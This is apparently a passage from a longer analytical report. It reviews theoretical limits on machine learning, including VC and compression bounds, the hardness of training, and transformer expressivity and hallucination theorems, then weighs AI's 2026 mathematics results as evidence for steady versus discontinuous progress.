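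In one common form, the theorem covers a set of models with VC dimension d and a sample of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(d × (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n],

where the true error is the chance of a mistake on a new case. The theorem assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source, but the source can be anything. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a straight line's true error is at most 5.8 percentage points above its training error. If the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the formula allows a difference of 130 points, which guarantees nothing.

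Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a guarantee can hold for every source only if the VC dimension is finite. Suppose the models can label 2n points in every possible way and the learner sees only n of them. The remaining labels could be set by coin tosses, as in Wolpert's theorem, and a guarantee for every source has to cover that case. A learner without the guarantee may still do well on a particular source, such as real photographs, whose labels are not set by coin tosses.

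In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how little the VC bound explains about modern networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training image and 86% of new ones correctly. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still fitted every training image, but labelled only 9.8% of new ones correctly, about the same as guessing.

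The VC bound was the same in both cases because the set of models and the number of examples were the same, so it cannot explain why the network generalized in only one of them. Standard techniques for discouraging memorization raised the accuracy on real labels only from 86% to 89%, so they were not the main reason the network generalized. Later experiments found that as models grow, the error on new cases often falls, rises near the size at which they can first fit all their training data, and then falls again.

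Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that these results need no new theory, because an older kind of bound already covers them. Before seeing the data, someone gives every model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The set of models can be enormous, as long as the chosen model had a reasonably high weight. One convenient rule gives more weight to models that compress to smaller files, which makes ln(1/P(h)) roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed file. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that fits its training data perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits has a true error of at most 26%. At about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the bound reaches 100% and is useless. The network in the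 experiment normally takes up 6.6 megabytes, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of more than 360 for the bound to be useful.

This bound does distinguish real labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all will almost never compress to less than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. For real labels, Wilson cites a result that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on the same kind of photographs.

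*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first meaningful guarantees of this kind for language models. Larger models compressed better and had better guarantees, but the compression was so severe that the models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) extended the method to a model with 70 billion weights that still wrote well after compression.

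Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations based on the simplicity of a single model leave a gap, because a model that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. Wilson's bound avoids part of this objection by fixing the language in advance. The bound works because few models can have short descriptions in any one language, so if one of them fits a lot of data, it is unlikely to do so by luck. But the bound only certifies a network after training, and does not explain why training on real data produces networks that compress so well.

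Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks tend more strongly toward compressible solutions, but mentions an experiment that offers a clue. Researchers kept choosing weights at random until a network fit the training data, and the results were competitive with those of ordinary training. Among networks that fit the training data, those that generalize seem to greatly outnumber those that don't. If so, the network's structure and the data explain more of AI's success than the optimization method does, which weakens the claim that AI is "just optimization".

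### Why hard training problems are easy in practice

In 1988 Blum and Rivest proved, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, that even for a network of three units, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network fit a given list of examples. Two of the units read n binary inputs, and the third reads the outputs of those two. Each unit compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold and outputs one of two values.

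The proof translates set splitting, another NP-complete problem, into training examples. The task in set splitting is to divide some items into two groups so that none of several given subsets falls entirely within one group. Each item becomes a negative example, with a 1 in that item's position and 0 everywhere else. Each subset becomes a positive example, with a 1 for each of its members and 0 everywhere else. The example with all zeros is also positive. Each of the two units that read the inputs divides the examples with a flat boundary, and the items beyond each boundary form one group. If all the members of a subset lay beyond the same boundary, the subset's positive example would too, and the network would misclassify it. The network can therefore fit the examples only if the two groups split every subset. A few extra examples prevent the third unit from combining the boundaries in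 some other way.

A later result is even more discouraging. According to Abrahamsen's *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, finding weights that keep a network's total error below a chosen level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that problem to be harder than any in NP.

Engineers avoid the difficulty mainly by using larger networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different examples of d numbers each. For their 50,000 photographs, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the networks they tested had. With a suitable network of this size, a perfect fit always exists, and a simple calculation finds it. The calculation orders the examples along some direction, gives each its own unit, and sets the output weights one example at a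 time. Ordinary training also worked, and took only slightly longer to fit random labels than real ones.

Blum and Rivest pointed out that examples that are hard for one network might be easy for another, or after a change in how the inputs are written. In one variant, a single unit can fit anything the three-unit network can if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This turns a hundred inputs into 5,050, but there are fast methods for training a single unit. Adding units does not always make training easy, since they also proved that training is hard for some networks with many more units. But a developer can choose a network that trains well, and does not need to find the best possible weights.

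### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like AI is computationally intractable. In the paper, an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can collect perfect examples of human behaviour in different situations and use any learning method, present or future. Each situation is a string of n bits. The engineer's program only has to choose human behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would, and the method only has to produce such a program some of the time. The paper calls this task AI-by-Learning.

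The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each input comes with a yes/no label, and it is guaranteed that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true. The proof has four steps.

1. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, as Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022.
2. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
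3. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the program it produces on new data.
4. If the program beats guessing, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 1.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even a coherent part of one.

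Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in step 3. The data from Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour quickly but fail on that data without any contradiction. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, which theorists have known since the 1980s. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels of photographs", the same proof would show that image recognition is intractable, although neural networks have been good at it since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

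Van Rooij and colleagues consider only data sources that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that these still include data scrambled by cryptographic functions, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything so hard to learn. A defender of van Rooij and colleagues could say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results look random. But their written working is also behaviour, and a learner that sees it has a much easier task.

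The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The conclusion also seems too strong, since children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. Evolution prepared their brains for the task, but a network's structure can also suit the data it learns from. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. A valid proof of impossibility would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Such a proof would still leave open whether AI could do the same work in a very different way from people, as chess programs do.

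### What a transformer can compute

Some theorems concern only transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it takes a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the text is. Each step can process all the tokens at once, which makes transformers fast to train but limits what they can compute.

According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how severe this limit is. They assumed that the precision of the network's calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Under that assumption, one pass can compute only what can be expressed in a logic whose statements refer to all positions in a text, to some position, or to more than half of them. This logic is enough to check whether most of the letters in a text are vowels.

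Following a long chain of changes is harder. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a text lists a series of swaps between cups. If a standard conjecture is true, no transformer can find the ball in one pass for lists of every length. But a model that can write out intermediate steps can note where the ball is after each swap, using only the previous note and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved a much more general version of this. If the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, so a reasoning model can in principle carry out any polynomial-time algorithm. An agent can also write an ordinary program and run it. Many claims about what transformers cannot do apply only to a single pass.

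Even the limit on a single pass concerns texts of unlimited length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one result remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so a network with enough layers could handle any list a person is likely to type. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

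Writing out steps also takes more computation, because each new token requires another pass through the model, and errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 10,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. In practice, these errors may restrict long chains of reasoning more than the limits proved in these theorems.

### Undecidability and inevitable mistakes

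Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, could do this. A programmer could use it to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

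Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats general intelligence as such a property and concludes that no procedure can certify it correctly in every case. An AI could not certify its own intelligence either, which would rule out self-improvement that depended on such certification.

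Self-improvement in practice does not depend on proving that each change is an improvement. A company can test a new model on many tasks and keep it if it does better, much as natural selection keeps useful changes without proof. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about individual programs, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem matters more for safety, because it means nobody can write a program that approves all safe software and rejects all unsafe software. Developers who want certainty have to limit themselves to software they can check.

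*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a similar argument, called diagonalization, to show that language models must sometimes give false answers. The proof lists all the models in some set, pairs each with a different question, and defines the right answer to that question as something other than the model's answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
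| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Right answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. More training does not help, because the list already includes every version of every model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* also proves that every model on the list makes infinitely many mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same kind of proof and acknowledges that the argument needs a source of right answers outside the list.

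That requirement greatly weakens the conclusion. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) states a version of the theorem in which a program can calculate the right answers. That program makes no mistakes on these questions, so it can't be on the list. The theorem therefore shows that no such list contains a perfect model for every possible set of right answers. It does not identify any ordinary question that all models must get wrong.

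A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong very rarely. If it is wrong only about questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it makes just six mistakes in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of argument. The theorem therefore has no bearing on how often a chatbot must invent a legal case or a medical reference.

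The argument also applies to people if their thinking is computable, since the list could include them. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate, and no person could fulfill the same request about themselves.

### Missing information and unfamiliar cases

The limits on learning that clearly affect real systems come from the data. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images, and neither a larger network nor a faster computer would have helped, because the examples contained no information about the answers. If chance reverses the answer in only 5% of yes/no cases, no predictor can be wrong less than 5% of the time in the long run. This kind of limit applies when AI forecasts elections or makes a diagnosis from a poor scan. An AI system can often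 get more information by running an experiment, but that may take months or years.

The other limit is that learning theory's guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. When they don't, a low error on old cases guarantees nothing about new ones. Leela's chess network had a mild form of this problem. It rejected winning sacrifices in rare positions because it had learned a caution that suited ordinary games. An agent that works in a changing economy, or among people who adapt to what it does, will have this problem constantly.

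In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They regard human beings and their surroundings as complex systems that no model we can build will capture. One reason they give is that these systems are non-ergodic, meaning even a very long record of the past may not represent the future. They attribute much of AI's apparent progress to flawed benchmarks and test questions that leaked into training data.

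Past data can be a poor guide to the future, but this doesn't prove that AI can't behave intelligently. People act sensibly in the same unpredictable surroundings without an accurate model of them, so intelligent behaviour can't require one. Leaked test questions explain some high benchmark scores, but not how an AI system solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

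## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of both claims

Mathematics is a good test of both claims because its open problems have long histories and a computer can check a proof. Within six months in 2026, AI systems went from solving the first open problem that impressed many mathematicians to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### From May to November

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, reports ten results, all found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade.

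Later that month, a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except a well-understood set, lie on one line. This would limit how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%.

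In September OpenAI's agents produced their proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. These equations are the subject of one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the agents' proof, an outside force drives the fluid. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (Terence Tao, November 2026) discusses a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that needs no such force.

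The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's figures, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% and fully solved about 6%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

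On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

| Date | Result | Checked by computer |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | Yes, in a later project |
| 1 August | Ten problems open for a decade or more | All ten |
| August | More than 66% of zeta zeros on the line | Yes |
| 8 September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under a smooth force, from about 10,000 agents in 88 hours | Yes |
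| 6 October | 372 open problems | 42% had a complete certificate |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Yes |

The checking was done in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that every step of a proof written in Lean follows from the axioms or from results it has already confirmed. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files for the ten August proofs contained no "sorry". The October proofs with Lean versions include those of the unique games conjecture and the new bound for matrix multiplication.

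The Riemann proof exists mainly as Lean code, roughly 17 million lines of it according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that Alpöge did not release a traditional paper. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library endorsed the proof the next day, and their announcement expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

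### The case for a discontinuity

On the morning after the October release, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. Taken literally, that is a jump of about thirty years, well above the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for technologies. But this was an expert's first impression, and OpenAI chose the release date. According to the file names, the unique games proof dates from 23 September and the matrix bound from 2 October, so the results came over at least nine days.

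Experts' forecasts were also badly wrong. In May Bill Gasarch suggested that the unit-distance result might be a "rare occurrence", because it was a counterexample and the mathematics it needed already existed. On 1 September he told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics again once AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and both agreed that this might take a while. Gasarch (2026) reported in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that it took a week. In January he had also guessed that the unique games conjecture would remain open for another ten to twenty years, as he admits in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), but the proof appeared in October.

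Fortnow did little better. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), he saw "a huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium problems, and complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about the class P. Four months later, OpenAI released its Lean proof of the unique games conjecture. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics.

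Surprise is evidence of a break with what people expected, but not necessarily with a measured trend, since none of these forecasts came from extrapolating one.

### The case for a steady rise

AI progress in mathematics could be tracked on FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, so a computer can check the model's. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位,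 *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

Faulty test problems could account for most of the apparent acceleration in the step from 38% to 97.6%. In odds, which avoid the ceiling at 100%, the scores rose 11-fold from launch to GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, and then 67-fold to 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that an update in June 2026, between those two scores, corrected twelve of the fifty Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Before that, a model could lose points for a right answer. If all of GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were on sound problems, it had solved about 60% of those. On this assumption, the one most favourable to a steady trend, adjusting the launch score in the same way gives an 18-fold rise followed by a 24-fold one.

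A steady rise of this kind can still produce a sudden jump in the number of theorems proved. Across the fourteen months, the unadjusted odds of solving a Tier 4 problem grew tenfold about every five months. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 4,000 open problems, so it solves about 40. Five months earlier, it would have solved about four, and few people outside the company would have noticed. Five months later, after the odds have risen tenfold, its chance on each problem is 9.2%, and it solves about 370.

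Two other tests fit this account. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models had one attempt at each of 68 important open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. When success is that rare, a model can improve a lot and still score zero. The First Proof project sets research problems whose solutions are known but unpublished. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model scored six or seven out of ten in the June round. In October, First Proof (2026) reported a score of nine for the best system. The cost of running that system fell from $3,200 to $1,888.

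| What one counts | Change | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 scores | 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months | Months at most |
| First Proof, best system | Two more problems out of ten between June and October | None visible |
| Progress in theoretical computer science, in Fortnow's judgement | One release against three decades | About 30 years |
| Time saved on the unique games conjecture, by Gasarch's forecast | Proof in months instead of 10 to 20 years | 10 to 20 years |

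Counting theorems is also a problem because they differ so much in importance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) contrasts the Riemann hypothesis with ten Erdős problems that OpenAI announced as solved in October 2025, which were so obscure that few people had worked on them. In a simple count, those ten would count for more than the Riemann hypothesis.

AI's mathematical ability seems to have risen steeply without a large jump, while the output of new theorems did jump compared with the human record. This supports the continuity claim less than it may seem to, because Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies here. Nobody looking at the Tier 4 scores in May knew which score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem.

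### How much of it was search

Some of this work was literally search. For the partial Riemann result, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent.

Enormous searches were not always necessary, though. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out swarms of ten thousand agents. These figures exclude failed attempts, but if each of the 4,000 attempts cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result would be about eleven times higher, which is still cheap.

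Extra search helped GPT-6 Astra on only some of the Erdős problems. Outside the official test, Epoch AI's researchers ran the model again on the same problems with larger budgets. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three more in some attempts but not others, so repetition helped on those. It failed all 172 attempts at the problems it never solved, so its average chance of success per attempt on those was probably below 2% and may have been far lower. Finding the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384.

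The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by George Tsoukalas and colleagues that solved nine open Erdős problems. It works the way people commonly picture AI mathematics, with a model proposing steps and a proof checker rejecting the bad ones. OpenAI seems to have produced its larger results differently. In August the model found its arguments first, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean afterwards. In September OpenAI's agents also finished their proof before translating it. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean version when OpenAI released them.

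In these cases Lean mainly checked finished proofs. During the search, the models themselves had to select which unfinished arguments to pursue. They probably acquired much of this ability through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If so, verifiers mattered at least as much in training as during the search.

A rough count shows how much that judgement contributes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, with ten sensible options at each step. That gives 10^1,000 candidate proofs. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 10^36 by now. Many different texts can prove the same theorem, but this blind search would have a good chance of finding one only if about 10^964 of the candidates were valid proofs.

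Suppose the Navier–Stokes run's 130 billion tokens were enough for about a million complete attempts. For one of them to succeed, each attempt needs about a one-in-a-million chance, so the model has to choose a workable step about 98.6% of the time. Random choice would find one 10% of the time. Real agents can go back and repair a bad step, so the figure is only illustrative. But nearly all the reduction from 10^1,000 possibilities to a million attempts comes from the model's ability to choose workable steps.

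The results also suggest that AI is good at more than finding examples. Search is well suited to finding counterexamples, since a single one can settle a question, but they make up only 21% of the October results. Most of the others prove general statements. Gasarch warns against making too much of the distinction between counterexamples and general proofs. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, for example, needed infinitely many counterexamples, which makes it close to a general proof.

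### Elliptic curves and human ideas

The search claim fits the record for elliptic curves best. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are fractions. From a few starting points, a simple geometric construction can produce all the rest. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

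Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to reach 30 and 31 within a few days. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that their prompt was relatively simple. By November, people using AI had found thousands of curves of rank 30 or 31, and the record was 32. At the old rate of one step in 18 years, going from 29 to 32 would have taken 54 years. It took two, so the jump is 52 years. As with matrix multiplication, the long lull before the jump makes it look larger.

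According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32. Even at that scale, blind search would have been hopeless, because the equation in *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) has one coefficient with 71 digits and another with more than a hundred, and there are over 10^170 equations with numbers that long.

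The search succeeded because it started from a technique that Elkies developed in 2006. He found a surface that yields unusually many high-rank curves when sliced in the right way. Li has since found several similar surfaces. Andrej Dujella, who keeps a table of the records, told Quanta Magazine that AI is "now a real participant in the search", but that a human built the object behind the records two decades ago. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected some secret general method to produce new records every week. That did not happen, and he sees no sign that any person or computer has such a method.

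Human ideas also shaped some of the more famous results. The Navier–Stokes proof built on a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had been extending with AI tools. Buckmaster believes OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress, and OpenAI denies that his work with its coding tool influenced the result. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The partial result in August is the clearest exception, because the person who requested it left every mathematical choice to Claude. But Anthropic describes even that result as extending earlier mathematicians' ideas in new ways.

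Gasarch jokes that AI is "merely combining known ideas", unlike most mathematicians. He suspects that 99% of theorems use mathematics that is already known. If he is right, AI's reliance on human ideas doesn't make its work inferior to ordinary research. This reliance may still limit AI on the few problems that need a new technique.

### What stayed out of reach

OpenAI got nothing it could publish from more than nine tenths of the problems it posed to its model. P versus NP is still open. Fortnow wrote in June that nobody had even a viable approach, and that theorists could not yet prove much weaker statements, such as that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm. In physics, OpenAI solved half of a Millennium problem in October by proving that a quantum theory of the strong nuclear force's carriers makes mathematical sense. The other half, called the mass gap, is to show that the theory's lightest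 particle has a mass above zero. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that it was still open late that month.

The limits in complexity theory concern infinite families of inputs, so these failures are not examples of them. P versus NP and the mass gap are single questions, and either might have a proof of a few hundred pages that nobody has thought of. Gasarch says ten years of failure by AI probably wouldn't show that known techniques can't solve a problem, because AI may not have tried every combination of them.

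### Fields without a cheap verifier

Lean makes even very long proofs easy to trust. The original disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. People only have to confirm that the formal statement at the top means what mathematicians intended, which is much less work than reading those lines.

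AI has improved less at the parts of mathematics that Lean can't check. First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade the October answers. They found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The best system got nine answers right, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition.

Other fields rely much more on that kind of judgement. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The experience of 2026 should carry over best to work that a computer can test quickly and completely, such as parts of programming and chip design. It should carry over partly to theoretical physics and engineering, where people can check a calculation but may need measurements to test its assumptions. It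 is least useful for predicting what will happen in fields such as medicine and public policy, where testing one idea may take years and a wrong answer can harm people before anyone detects it.
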